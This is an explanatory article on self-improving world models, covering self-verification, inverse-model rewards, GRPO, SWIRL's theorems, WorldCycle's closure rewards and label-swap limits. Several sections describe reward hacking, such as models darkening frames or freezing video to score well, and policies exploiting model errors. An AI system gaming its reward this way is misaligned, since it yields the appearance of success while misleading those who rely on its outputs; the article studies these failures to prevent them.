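# How world models can improve without external supervision: self-verification, self-reward and self-play

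## World models, and what counts as learning without external supervision

A world model is a learned function f that predicts the next state of the world from the present state s and an action a. The prediction is usually written ŝ′ = f(s, a), and training adjusts f to bring ŝ′ close to the true next state s′.

Consider a robot in front of a closed door. The state s includes the robot's position and the door's angle, the action a is "push", and s′ is the same scene with the door ten degrees open. If the door is bolted, the correct s′ is a door that is still shut, with the robot's hand pressed against it. A useful model predicts the outcome in both cases, and also for "pull", "push near the hinge" and "wait". In practice, a robot can rarely observe s directly. It has camera images, which may not show the bolt, so many world models compress the history of images into an internal state and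 predict how that state changes.

The idea of a world model is older than machine learning. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from around 1990, combined acting, model learning and planning in one loop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces this history and finds no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one. Some researchers apply the term to programs that generate convincing video. A robot needs a world model in a narrower sense, one that takes an action as input, because predictions that ignore the action can't help it choose what to do.

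*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates two components that later methods check against each other. The forward model predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. The inverse model, short for inverse dynamics model, infers the action from s and s′. Given pictures of a door closed and then ajar, a sound inverse model outputs "push". More than one action can sometimes fit, since a shove with the shoulder would leave the same two pictures. *Self-Improving World Modelling with Latent Actions* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity among the reasons inverse models are brittle when labelled examples are few.

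### What the predictions are for

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses of these models. In planning, a search procedure feeds candidate action sequences to the model and picks the one with the best predicted result, such as pushing a door at once or drawing the bolt first. In learning from imagination, predicted experience replaces real experience in training a policy, the rule (usually a trained network) by which an agent chooses its actions. Even if the policy never uses the model again after training, it can keep the model's mistakes. The third use is evaluation, where the model predicts how well an existing policy would perform so that it can be ranked against others. This ranking is of little use if the model and the policy share blind spots.

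World models are appealing largely because they avoid the practical limits of training in the real world. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists several of these limits: robots wear out, collisions cannot be undone, each trial shows only the outcome of the action taken, and laboratories have few robots to run in parallel. A world model can simulate thousands of pushes without damaging a robot or its surroundings.

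### How small errors grow

All three uses depend on rollouts, which are sequences of steps, either real or predicted by the world model. To predict ten steps ahead, the model uses its own ŝ′ as the next s and repeats, so each error becomes part of the input to the next prediction.

Let ε be the largest error the model adds in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error (the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics). The error e then obeys e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε. Starting from a correct state, the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)), which equals ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) unless L is exactly 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. If the door model is off by one degree per step, the bound after ten steps is ten degrees with L = 1 and about 26 degrees with L = 1.2, enough to confuse a gap the robot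 fits through with one it does not. With L = 0.8, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds five degrees.

*SmallWorlds* (2025), which tested several world models in isolated environments, found that the error of one model, MoSim, was relatively low in the short term but grew exponentially as the rollout lengthened. Three other models worsened much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell with time, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict. A model's one-step error is therefore a poor predictor of its error at the tenth step. The tenth step is also harder to check because, as *WorldCycle* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody has the true final state for an arbitrary sequence of actions.

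### Learning from recordings, and where it stops helping

World models are usually trained without an annotator. An engineer collects recorded triples (s, a, s′), hides s′, has the model predict it, and uses the error to correct the model. This is called self-supervised learning because the correct answer is already in the recording. The method scales well. For example, V-JEPA 2, one of the systems in the survey *World Models* (2026), has a video encoder of 1.2 billion parameters that learned by filling in masked parts of more than a million hours of internet video. A small amount of robot data was then enough to make it respond to actions. Self-supervised learning still depends on outside information, because every recorded s′ is a fact about the world that the model did not produce.

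This method is limited by what the recordings contain. A collection of robot demonstrations will hold thousands of competent pushes at a door's handle and almost no pushes beside the hinge, because the people who recorded it wanted the door open. A policy needs only good actions, but Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Verifier* that a world model must also be reliable for suboptimal, exploratory and random actions, since a planner compares them and a half-trained policy takes them. More footage of the same kind does not close the gap. Wang and colleagues stress the importance of having data on the outcome of a particular action in a particular scene, which is different from having a large dataset or varied images. Driving models that learn only from safe expert drivers likewise fail on hazardous manoeuvres, a weakness that the Shanghai team report as the starting point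 for their system, ReSim.

One way to collect examples of failure is to let a robot play on its own. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a robot world model that learns from unlabelled autonomous play and predicts failures involving contact better as a result. However, most of the play data consist of near-identical transitions. Informative accidents are rare, and each one takes robot time to collect. This is why there is interest in training signals that do not require a recorded next state (s′) for each case.

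### Self-verification, self-reward and self-play

Self-verification is checking a prediction with the system's own components or with a constraint known in advance. For example, suppose the forward model predicts that "push" leaves the closed door ajar. The inverse model then infers an action from the closed door and the predicted open one. If it outputs "pull", at least one of the two models is wrong. A constraint can also reveal an error. If a door swings freely, opening it ten degrees and then closing it ten degrees must restore the first picture, whatever the door looks like.

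A failed check is more informative than a passed one, because a false prediction can still pass. Suppose an agent pushes a bolted door and the forward model wrongly predicts that it swings open. The inverse model still infers "push", since pushing is what usually opens a closed door. This matches the agent's action, so the prediction passes.

In self-reward, the learning system computes a score for its own output and trains to raise it. The inverse model's confidence in "push" can serve as this score. Unlike a check that only sorts predictions, a reward trains the model to produce whatever passes the check.

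In self-play, copies or roles of one system set each other tasks or compete. One copy might propose pushing a door while a chair stands behind it, and another predicts the result. It makes sense to reward the proposer for tasks that the predictor cannot yet solve but can learn to. The two copies alone can establish only that they agree, so the prediction must be checked against a real push, a simulator or a fixed set of rules.

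Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change the model: a policy produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. One common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each input, the policy samples a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each output receives an advantage A_k = (r_k − m)/σ, where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the log-probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to A_k, and usually adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. Suppose the input is "closed door, push" and the policy predicts four next states. The inverse model assigns "push" a probability of 0.9 for two of them and 0.1 for the other two. If the rewards are the natural logarithms of these probabilities,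 about −0.1 and −2.3, the mean is −1.2, the standard deviation is 1.1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because only differences within the group count, four equally bad predictions give no training signal, and if all four are wrong to different degrees, training still makes the least bad one more likely. In this example the policy is the world model and its outputs are predicted states, which is how Qiu and colleagues use GRPO in their system, SWIRL.

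### What still comes from outside

External supervision is information about correctness from outside the learning system. It takes several forms, which require different amounts of work to collect. A human label is a person's judgment of one prediction, such as whether a door moves correctly. A real outcome is what the camera records after the robot pushes, either earlier for a dataset or just now for a test. Each human label or real outcome covers a single case, and the next case takes as much work again. An action label records only the command given at that moment, such as "push". The model needs this label to connect a change to its cause, although the label doesn't show whether a prediction is correct. Robot logs routinely include action labels, which internet videos of people opening doors lack.

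Other kinds of outside information are reusable. A pretrained judge is a separately trained network that can score any number of predicted clips for realism or for whether the door moved as commanded, but any errors it has apply to all of them. A simulator computes s′ on demand from rules people programmed. A known law, such as the return of the door to its starting angle, takes one line of mathematics to write and covers endless cases, but it can fail. For example, a door that latches shut does not reopen at a light pull. Checks against a known law count as self-verification here because no outside party inspects the individual prediction, but the law itself is human knowledge.

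Researchers define self-improvement broadly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the loop run without continuous human supervision, but allows teacher models, verifiers, critics and reward models inside it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether the signal is a demonstration the model generated, a judgement the system made of its own output, or experience from an environment. It also gives EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, as a cautionary example. EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules and appeared to improve itself, but its success depended heavily on Lenat, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

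Listing each method's inputs is therefore more useful than relying on the prefix "self". The table does this for SWIRL, WorldCycle, World Action Verifier and Self-Play Pretraining (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*). Self-Play Pretraining trains a world model only in a loose sense, because its learner predicts the next byte of a sequence and does not take actions as input.

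| System | Outside inputs before self-improvement starts | Outside inputs while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWIRL (Qiu and colleagues) | Pretrained language and vision-language models; a supervised warm-up, which for the language models uses half of the action-annotated episodes | Real pairs of states (before and after), without action labels |
| WorldCycle (Gu and colleagues) | A pretrained video world model; the knowledge of which actions undo each other | A point tracker, an action-following score and a visual-quality score |
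| World Action Verifier (Liu and colleagues) | A small set of action-labelled robot interactions; a large set of videos without action labels | The environment's actual response to each action the system selects |
| Self-Play Pretraining (Cowsik and colleagues) | The rules of a fixed universal computer; natural text and DNA data, for tuning settings only | The output of that computer for each program the generator proposes |

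No row has a person marking predictions while the loop runs, but each includes something the learning system cannot change. The rows differ considerably in how directly it bears on whether a prediction is true.

### How such training goes wrong

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. For example, if a forward model is rewarded for the inverse model's confidence that the action was "push", it might learn to draw the robot's arm fully extended in every picture because that reliably indicates pushing, even if it also draws the door passing through the wall. Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding sequences for being hard to predict but decided against it, because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by mixing in random bytes.

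Model exploitation occurs when a policy learns to take advantage of the world model's errors. For example, a world model might wrongly predict that a light tap beside the hinge throws the door open. A policy that trains inside the model will find the tap and score perfectly, but the door will stay shut when the real robot taps it. This happens partly by chance, but also because an optimiser selects the most favourable predictions, and in a flawed model many of these are favourable because they are mistaken. The Shanghai team write that planning inside a learned model "actively searches for model errors".

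Collapse is a lasting loss of accuracy or variety as a system trains on its own signals or outputs. A model that learns mainly from doors it has imagined may lose rare cases, such as jammed doors or doors off their hinges, and eventually imagine only doors that open smoothly. A model's internal state can also collapse. If the only goal is to make that state easy to predict, the model can map every image to the same state and reach zero error while representing nothing about the images. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) counter this by requiring that an inverse model can recover the action from successive internal states, which is impossible if all the states are identical.

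### Four views on where a check can come from

There are four views of what can supply a trustworthy check, although many systems combine them. The first is that a world model can train on the agreement between its own parts, as SWIRL does with a forward and an inverse model. The second is that laws known in advance can be used to test predictions for which no recording exists. WorldCycle, for example, uses the reversibility of camera movements. The third is that internal checks should be used to choose which real experiments to run, and the results should be used to judge the predictions, as in World Action Verifier. The fourth is that self-play can supply both the tasks and the training data. Self-Play Pretraining takes this idea furthest, with two networks that start from random weights.

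## First view: a world model can be trained on agreement between its own parts

SWIRL, the system by Qiu and colleagues, learns from recordings without action labels, such as most online videos, by inferring the missing actions. The argument is that recognising an action is easier than predicting its outcome. A model must produce a whole image to predict what a kitchen looks like after someone opens a drawer, but it needs only a few words to name the action from images taken before and after. A fairly good inverse model, which infers actions, can therefore score the predictions of a weaker forward model, which predicts outcomes, for every pair of frames in an archive. World Action Verifier, by Liu and colleagues, uses the same difference in difficulty to choose which real interactions to collect.

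### How SWIRL trains its two models

Let x be the current state, z the action, y the real next state and ŷ a predicted one. The forward model gives the probability P(y|x,z), and the inverse model gives Q(z|x,y). In the visual experiments, the states are images and the actions are short phrases such as "turning a bottle upside down". In the text experiments, the states are written descriptions of, for example, a web page or a software tool's output.

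Each round has two phases, and the inverse model stays fixed during the first. Suppose x shows a cup in the middle of a table and y shows it on the left. The inverse model takes both images and infers z, "move the cup left". The forward model then receives x and z, but not y, and generates a group of candidate images. Each candidate ŷ gets the reward log Q(z|x,ŷ), the log-probability the inverse model assigns to "move the cup left" when given ŷ instead of y. GRPO then trains the forward model on these rewards. A candidate with the cup still in the middle gets a low reward because it shows no sign of a move.

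In phase two the forward model stays fixed. The inverse model proposes a group of actions for the real pair, and the reward for each action is log P(y|x,z) under the forward model. If the cup moved left in the real pair, "move the cup left" should make the real image more probable than "lift the cup" does. The usual GRPO penalty keeps the inverse model close to where it began the round. The improved inverse model then supplies the rewards for the next round.

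Holding one model fixed at a time gives the other a steady target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* that the internal representation is prone to collapse under the simpler approach of training a world model jointly with the model that infers its actions.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove one theorem for each phase. The first concerns the conditional mutual information I(Z; Ŷ | X), which measures how much a predicted image reveals about the action to someone who already has the starting image. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty,

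I(Z; Ŷ | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | Ŷ, X).

The first term is the uncertainty about the action before seeing the prediction, and the second is what remains afterwards. During phase one the first term cannot change, because the actions come from a fixed dataset through a fixed inverse model. The second term, with its minus sign, equals the average of log p\*(z|x,ŷ), where p\* is the exact probability of the action given the predicted image. Computing p\* would require a sum over every possible action phrase, so SWIRL uses Q in its place. The substitution can only lower the average. The shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p\* and Q, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Therefore

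I(Z; Ŷ | X) ≥ H(Z | X) + E[log Q(z|x,ŷ)].

The last term is the average reward in phase one, so raising the reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound is close to the true value only if Q is accurate on images generated by the forward model, which may look unlike the real images Q was trained on. According to the theorem, predictions for different actions become easier to tell apart. The real outcome y affects the bound only through the choice of z, and SWIRL never compares ŷ with y in phase one.

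The second theorem concerns the probability that the forward model gives to the real outcome when nobody has specified the action. Let π(z|x) be a prior, meaning the probability of each action before the outcome is available. Then P(y|x) is the sum over all actions of P(y|x,z)·π(z|x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z|x,y) turns this sum into an average over actions drawn from Q:

log P(y|x) = log E[P(y|x,z)·π(z|x) / Q(z|x,y)].

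The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives

log P(y|x) ≥ E[log P(y|x,z)] − KL(Q(z|x,y) ‖ π(z|x)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term is the average reward in phase two, and its second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Phase two therefore raises the ELBO, provided the penalty's weight β is exactly 1. Qiu and colleagues used 0.1 in the experiments for which they report β, so the reward counted ten times as much relative to the penalty as in the theorem. The proof also requires a prior that depends only on x, but the inverse model at the start of the round, which serves as the prior, also takes y as input.

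Each theorem holds while the other model stays fixed. The two phases raise different quantities, so a gain in one can partly undo a gain in the other, and nothing guarantees that the whole loop keeps improving. Neither theorem implies that the forward model's predictions are true.

### Two models that agree and are both wrong

Suppose a table has one cup, which can move left or right, and each movement appears in half of the real pairs. In one system both models use the words "left" and "right" correctly, and in another both swap them. Each model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and the other answer 0.1.

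| | Correct models | Swapped models |
|---|---|---|
| Action inferred when the real cup moves left | "left" | "right" |
| Image predicted for that action | Cup on the left | Cup on the left |
| Phase-one reward for that image | log 0.9 | log 0.9 |
| Phase-two reward for that action | log 0.9 | log 0.9 |
| Mutual information between action and prediction | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Image predicted when a robot receives the command "left" | Cup on the left | Cup on the right |

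The two systems differ only in the last row, which SWIRL's rewards do not measure. The swapped system fits every real pair as well as the correct one, but a planner using it to move the cup left would send the command "right".

The swap is an instance of a general limit. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) shows that when actions are missing from the data, a learner can recover them at best up to a permutation of their labels. Recordings from a single source do not allow even that. For example, if a television in a video changes channel, the set may be faulty or a viewer outside the picture may be using the remote. Recordings of several viewers with different habits can separate the two explanations, if the viewer's identity affects the screen only through the button pressed. The names of the buttons stay arbitrary until someone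 supplies a few labelled examples.

A partial swap is harder to notice. In an example from Lachapelle's *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025), label 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. He proves that a suitably regularised learner avoids this if, among other conditions, an action's effect varies continuously with the state, different actions always have different effects, and the states in which each action occurs form one connected region. The bolted door breaks the second condition because pushing it has the same effect as leaving it alone. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) concludes that observations alone cannot in general identify the true action, and compares the problem to recovering u from u², where 1 and −1 give the same result.

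### What ties the labels to the world

SWIRL avoids the swap in practice mainly because its models are already trained. The actions are phrases in English, and the models have learned from pretraining how words such as "left" are used. For the visual experiments, Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Liquid, a model with seven billion parameters that handles both text and images, on roughly 400,000 labelled image edits. Besides settling what the labels mean, this warm-up raised Liquid's score on a general image-editing test from 0.03 to 3.06 out of 10.

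The later training amplifies whatever the warm-up has established. Suppose the inverse model identifies a leftward move correctly with a probability of only 0.6. In phase one, for the action "left", an image of the cup on the left then receives a reward of log 0.6, and an image of it on the right receives log 0.4. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even this small difference produces a full-sized training signal towards the correct image. If the probability were 0.4, training would push towards the wrong image instead. In this simple case, the warm-up only has to make the inverse model right more often than wrong about each action, and it is most likely to fail for rare actions.

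The penalty for moving away from the starting model also resists a swap, though weakly at the value used. Suppose the forward model has swapped its labels but the inverse model has not. Phase two then rewards the inverse model for swapping too. With β = 1, the best compromise between reward and penalty is to give each word a probability of one half, but with β = 0.1 the inverse model swaps almost completely. In the proof, the starting model is the one at the beginning of the current round, so small changes can accumulate over several rounds.

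Real next states push the inferred actions to account for the changes that actually occur. If the inverse model output "push" for every pair of images, it would lose reward in phase two whenever y showed a drawer sliding out, because the forward model gives that image a low probability after "push". Real next states also keep phase one supplied with a realistic mix of actions. However, they cannot determine which name belongs to which change, and they affect the forward model only indirectly, through the inverse model.

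The two models can also agree without learning about actions if the inverse model, which sees the outcome, passes a description of it to the forward model in place of an action. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* with LAPA, whose actions are learned codes rather than phrases. They used robot footage in which each scene exists with two different robot bodies, and gave the inverse model a first frame with one robot and a next frame with the other. If the code had held only the action, the forward model would have drawn the first robot moving. Instead, it drew something close to the second robot. The drawing's image similarity to the first robot's real next frame fell by 7.3 decibels, while its similarity to the second robot's frame was only 1.9 decibels below normal.

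Background changes make the problem worse. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* that, in a simplified linear model, this kind of learning behaves much like principal component analysis, which keeps the largest variations in the data whatever their cause. But labelling just 2.5% of the data improved later performance by a factor of 4.3 on average in control tasks with irrelevant motion in view, according to *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025).

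Qiu and colleagues checked SWIRL for a related kind of cheating, in which the actions shrink to short code words. They found none. More than 94% of the inferred phrases stayed distinct, and GPT-2, an older language model, still rated them as natural English. The phrases averaged about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), against about seven in the reference data. The team takes the extra length as a sign of more detailed instructions, but longer phrases also leave more room for facts about the outcome. None of these checks would detect a swap, since "left" and "right" are equally natural. A comparison with labelled actions gives better evidence. The inverse model's score rose from 6.37 to about 6.57 out of 10 over three rounds, when a widespread swap should have lowered it.

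### What SWIRL gained

The main visual test was AURORA-Bench, in which the model generates the image that should follow an action. Its five parts cover image editing, two sets of real-world actions, spatial reasoning and scenes from a physics engine, according to *Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (2025), which describes SWIRL's predecessor. ByteMorph covers movements of the camera, objects and people. In WorldPredictionBench, the model predicts up to six steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged the images on all three.

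| Benchmark | After supervised training | Phase one only | Both phases, separate weights | Both phases, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA-Bench | 4.36 | 4.83 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| ByteMorph | 43.38 | 54.57 | 53.77 | 55.72 |
| WorldPredictionBench | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 1.68 |

In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues report gains of 16% on AURORA-Bench, 28% on ByteMorph and 16% on WorldPredictionBench, each from a different version of the method. Much of the improvement comes from training the forward model against a fixed inverse model, and the second phase made the result on WorldPredictionBench worse.

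Repeating the loop added little after the first round. On AURORA-Bench with separate weights, the score rose from 4.36 to 4.96 in the first round, then was 5.06 in the second and 4.98 in the third. The last difference is too small to establish a decline. When the team varied only the number of candidates per group, scores ranged from 4.68 to 4.90 with no steady trend. Still, there is no sign in these results that the model keeps improving over many rounds.

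Sharing weights saves memory because one network serves as both the forward and the inverse model. With this setup, the AURORA-Bench score peaked at 5.00, and the inverse model's own score fell in the third round, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to interference between the two tasks. Even separate networks are not fully independent, because both start from the same fine-tuned model and can share mistakes inherited from it.

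The details are consistent with a method that learns from the changes its videos contain. On ByteMorph, the version with separate weights improved from 43.13 to 58.69 on object motion but fell from 57.23 to 54.08 on camera zoom, and the unlabelled videos were mostly shot with stationary cameras. On the spatial part of AURORA-Bench, where swapping left and right should lower the score, the score rose from 3.60 to 4.32. On the physics-engine part, it barely changed, from 7.00 to 6.96. Long sequences remained very hard. On WorldPredictionBench, the phase-one version's score fell from 3.24 at the first step to 1.08 at the sixth, while the supervised model's fell from 3.09 to 0.97.

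The choice of judge limits what we can conclude from these scores. On WorldPredictionBench, GPT-4o saw the starting image, the action and the prediction, but not an image of what really happened, and judged whether the prediction applied the action correctly. SWIRL's phase-one reward depends on almost the same question, so an image that shows the action clearly can score well with both the inverse model and the judge even if the physical result is wrong. On AURORA-Bench, two automatic measures changed far less than GPT-4o's scores. The average CLIP score stayed at 0.84, and the average DiscEdit score rose from 0.36 to 0.38.

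The text experiments avoid this weakness because they score predictions against reference texts. On StableToolBench, where a language model predicts the response of a software tool, SWIRL raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, from 12.85 to 14.61. Nearly all the gain came from two of the five groups of test cases. On the hardest group, failed calls to unfamiliar tools, the score fell from 2.99 to 2.92. Scores on two other text benchmarks barely changed, and the supervised model was already close to the maximum on at least one measure for each.

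The strongest result in favour of agreement as a training signal comes from comparing SWIRL with ordinary supervised learning on the same videos. For the supervised comparison, Qiu and colleagues had the inverse model label the videos with actions, then trained the forward model to reproduce the real next frame from each inferred action. One version continued training from the supervised model, and another merged the old and new data. As the number of samples grew from 3,200 to 12,800, the first version's score fell from 3.98 to 3.88 and the second's from 4.15 to 4.01, both below the supervised model's 4.36. SWIRL's score rose from 4.27 to 4.73.

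This is surprising, since the supervised versions learned directly from real outcomes and SWIRL's forward model did not. The team's explanation is that one change has many valid descriptions, and imitation trains the model on a single, possibly noisy one. Wrong labels may also harm SWIRL less. If the cup moves left and the inverse model infers "lift the cup", supervised training teaches the forward model that lifting moves a cup left. In phase one, SWIRL instead rewards the forward model for producing an image in which the inverse model recognises lifting, and doesn't use the mislabelled outcome.

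### Rewards that use recorded outcomes or actions

Recordings that include the actions allow a more direct reward. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also uses GRPO, but scores each predicted next state by its distance from the true one. A model that swapped "left" and "right" would lose reward at once. However, every training example must include the action and its outcome.

In text games, this reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.9% after supervised training to 57.0%, and a version tailored to the task reached 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. Most of the gain came from cases in which the action changed nothing, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 83.7%. When the action did change something, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.8%. For web pages, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 49.9% to 65.1%, and an agent that planned with the model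 completed 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%.

*RLVR-World* reports that, on video of a robot arm, a few hundred steps of training with the reward cut the perceptual error over seven predicted frames from 14.8 to 13.4, whereas 150,000 more steps of ordinary training only brought it to 14.5. The rate at which the model repeated a frame fell from 48.6% to 9.9%. However, the original model overtook the reward-trained one when each produced up to 100 predictions and only the best counted. The reward made good predictions more frequent but did not extend the range of what the model could predict. Improvement also levelled off within hundreds of steps, so early saturation is not limited to rewards based on agreement.

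*Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RLIR, that lies between the two approaches. A Minecraft world model generates video from a recorded sequence of commands, and an inverse model infers the commands from that video. The reward is the share of frames on which the inferred and recorded commands match, so computing it does not require the true next frame. The inverse model was trained beforehand on 2,000 hours of gameplay with recorded commands and stays fixed throughout. If the world model swapped commands, the inverse model would therefore not learn the same swap, and the reward would fall close to zero.

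For world models with about 700 million parameters, RLIR raised the F1 score for following commands from 0.70 to 0.81 in one design and from 0.77 to 0.83 in another. The same inverse model produces both this score and the reward, so the score is not an independent test. Similarity to the real frames also improved by about half a decibel in each design, and people preferred the results in a small comparison. Real gameplay scores only 0.87 because the inverse model makes mistakes, and Ye and colleagues accept that its accuracy limits how well their method can work.

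They also tried the reward that Wu and colleagues used for video. It left command-following almost unchanged, at 0.71 and 0.77, and the world models learned to darken the whole picture, because part of the training footage was dark and darker frames reduced the average error. Comparing predictions with real outcomes rules out swapped labels, but it can still reward the wrong thing if the measure of distance is poor. The inverse model was largely insensitive to brightness, which made RLIR harder to exploit this way.

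Rewards from inverse models can also be used for robots, with a similar limit. *EVA* (2026), which converts predicted robot videos into commands, ran those commands in a simulator and compared the rewards for ten successes and ten failures on each of three tasks. Successes generally had higher rewards, but a high reward did not guarantee success. One reason, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), is that an inverse model can output an action even for a predicted change that is physically impossible.

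## Second view: laws known in advance can check predictions

A reward based on a learned inverse model can be wrong where the model is wrong. Using a law known in advance avoids this source of error, because the law does not have to be learned. WorldCycle, by Gu and colleagues, bases a training reward on one such law for video world models whose actions are camera movements. If a camera in a still room turns 30 degrees left and then 30 degrees right, it must end on the view it started from.

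### What a closed cycle reveals

Earlier methods scored short clips one at a time because nobody has the true final frame for an arbitrary sequence of commands. They miss errors that are acceptable within each clip but add up over a long rollout.

Let T₁ be the true change that the first action makes to the state. A trained model applies a slightly different change, T₁ ∘ E₁, where E₁ is a small error and ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. Over n actions, the model's total change is

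T̂ = (Tₙ ∘ Eₙ) ∘ … ∘ (T₁ ∘ E₁).

The correct total change is Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₁. If the second half of the sequence undoes the first half in reverse order, the true changes cancel, and the correct final picture is the starting picture, which the system already has. Any difference between the predicted final picture and the starting picture comes from prediction errors.

The errors can also cancel. If the model turns the camera only 20 degrees whenever the command is 30, in both directions, the cycle closes perfectly even though every turn was wrong. It also closes if the model swaps left and right. Closure tests whether one action undoes another, but not whether either action did what it should.

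### The two closure rewards

To compare two frames, Gu and colleagues use CoTracker, a pretrained network that follows points from one image to another. If N points have positions pₙ in one frame and qₙ in the other, and the frames have height H and width W, the distance is

d = Σ‖pₙ − qₙ‖ / (N(H + W)).

In a picture 600 pixels high and 1,000 wide, an average shift of 16 pixels gives d = 0.01. The calculation leaves out points that the tracker cannot match reliably, so an object that vanishes may not lower the reward.

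The spatial closure reward applies to a cycle of m actions followed by their m inverses. Let oᵢ be the frame after i actions. Each frame on the way out should match its mirror image in time on the way back:

R_spatial = (1/(m + 1)) Σ exp(−α·d(oᵢ, o₂ₘ₋ᵢ)), for i from 0 to m.

The constant α sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Take the four-step cycle "forward", "turn right", "turn left", "back", so that m = 2. Suppose the scaled distance α·d is 0.5 between the first and last frames and 0.2 between the frames after steps one and three. The formula compares the frame after step two, the turning point, with itself, so that distance is 0. The reward is (e^−0.5 + e^−0.2 + e^0)/3 = (0.607 + 0.819 + 1)/3, or about 0.81. A reward based only on the last frame would show that the model had drifted, but not where the drift began.

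A model can return to its starting point in every cycle and still behave inconsistently. For example, it might move one metre forward and back in the first cycle but only half a metre in the second. The temporal reward therefore repeats the cycle up to eight times and compares each frame with the frame at the same step of the first cycle, again averaging exp(−α·d). Comparing with the first cycle helps catch slow drift, which could look negligible from one cycle to the next.

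Training starts from about 4,000 captioned images and needs no recorded video. For each image and cycle, the model generates 16 rollouts, and training compares their rewards within the group, as in GRPO. Only the spatial reward is active for the first 300 steps, because comparing repeated cycles provides little information until single cycles roughly close. After that, both rewards are active so that the model keeps its ability to close a cycle while learning to repeat it.

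### The frozen picture

A model that outputs the starting image at every step, whatever the actions are, gets the maximum score of 1 on both closure rewards. This is the extreme case of the error described above, since a model that turns 20 degrees instead of 30 still closes the cycle, and so does one that turns 10 degrees or not at all.

Gu and colleagues therefore add two scores from outside the model. The first measures action-following, and *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the same base model. A separate 3D vision network estimates the camera's path from the generated clip, and a program compares that path with the commands. The second score comes from HPSv3, a network that estimates how much people would like an image. The weights are 1 for spatial closure, 0.5 for temporal consistency, 2 for action-following and 1 for visual quality. A frozen video still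 gets the full 1.5 for spatial closure and temporal consistency, but it loses much of the score it could get with movement.

The WorldCycle experiments include no version without the action score, so they do not show how quickly the model's videos would become static without it. In the WorldCompass experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on visual quality alone, and the videos did become static. Accuracy on basic commands fell from 64.3% to 35.9%, while the quality score rose from 1.90 to 4.19, higher than the 3.72 reached by training on both scores. On combined commands, such as moving forward while turning, training on the action score alone raised accuracy from 19.7% to 36.4% but lowered quality from −0.33 to −2.67. Training on both scores raised accuracy to 54.8% and quality to 0.73.

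These results suggest that the quality score in WorldCycle, which is meant to stop the images from degrading, does little to prevent freezing and may encourage it. Of the four terms, only the action score directly favours movement.

Other teams have met the same problem with different geometric rewards. *WorldAlign* (2026) rewards a video whose still regions fit a single 3D reconstruction, and adds a camera-motion reward because changing the viewpoint less also improves the fit. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) tracks pixels forwards and backwards between frames, and adds a fidelity reward because nearly static videos score well. Some models produce nearly static outputs even without a geometric reward. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image and video generators on movements followed by their inverses, and found that 66.3% of the return steps were nearly static. Reinforcement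 learning can only amplify what a model already produces, and nearly static outputs are evidently common.

The action score does not rule out the milder version of the error. It sorts the estimated camera path into a fixed set of movements and accepts a change of position if it matches the command under any of five thresholds. A model that consistently moves half as far as it should can therefore pass both this score and the closure check. This failure is realistic, since Long and colleagues found that, among outputs that moved in the right direction, 61% of small movements and 71% of large ones missed the requested distance by more than a fifth.

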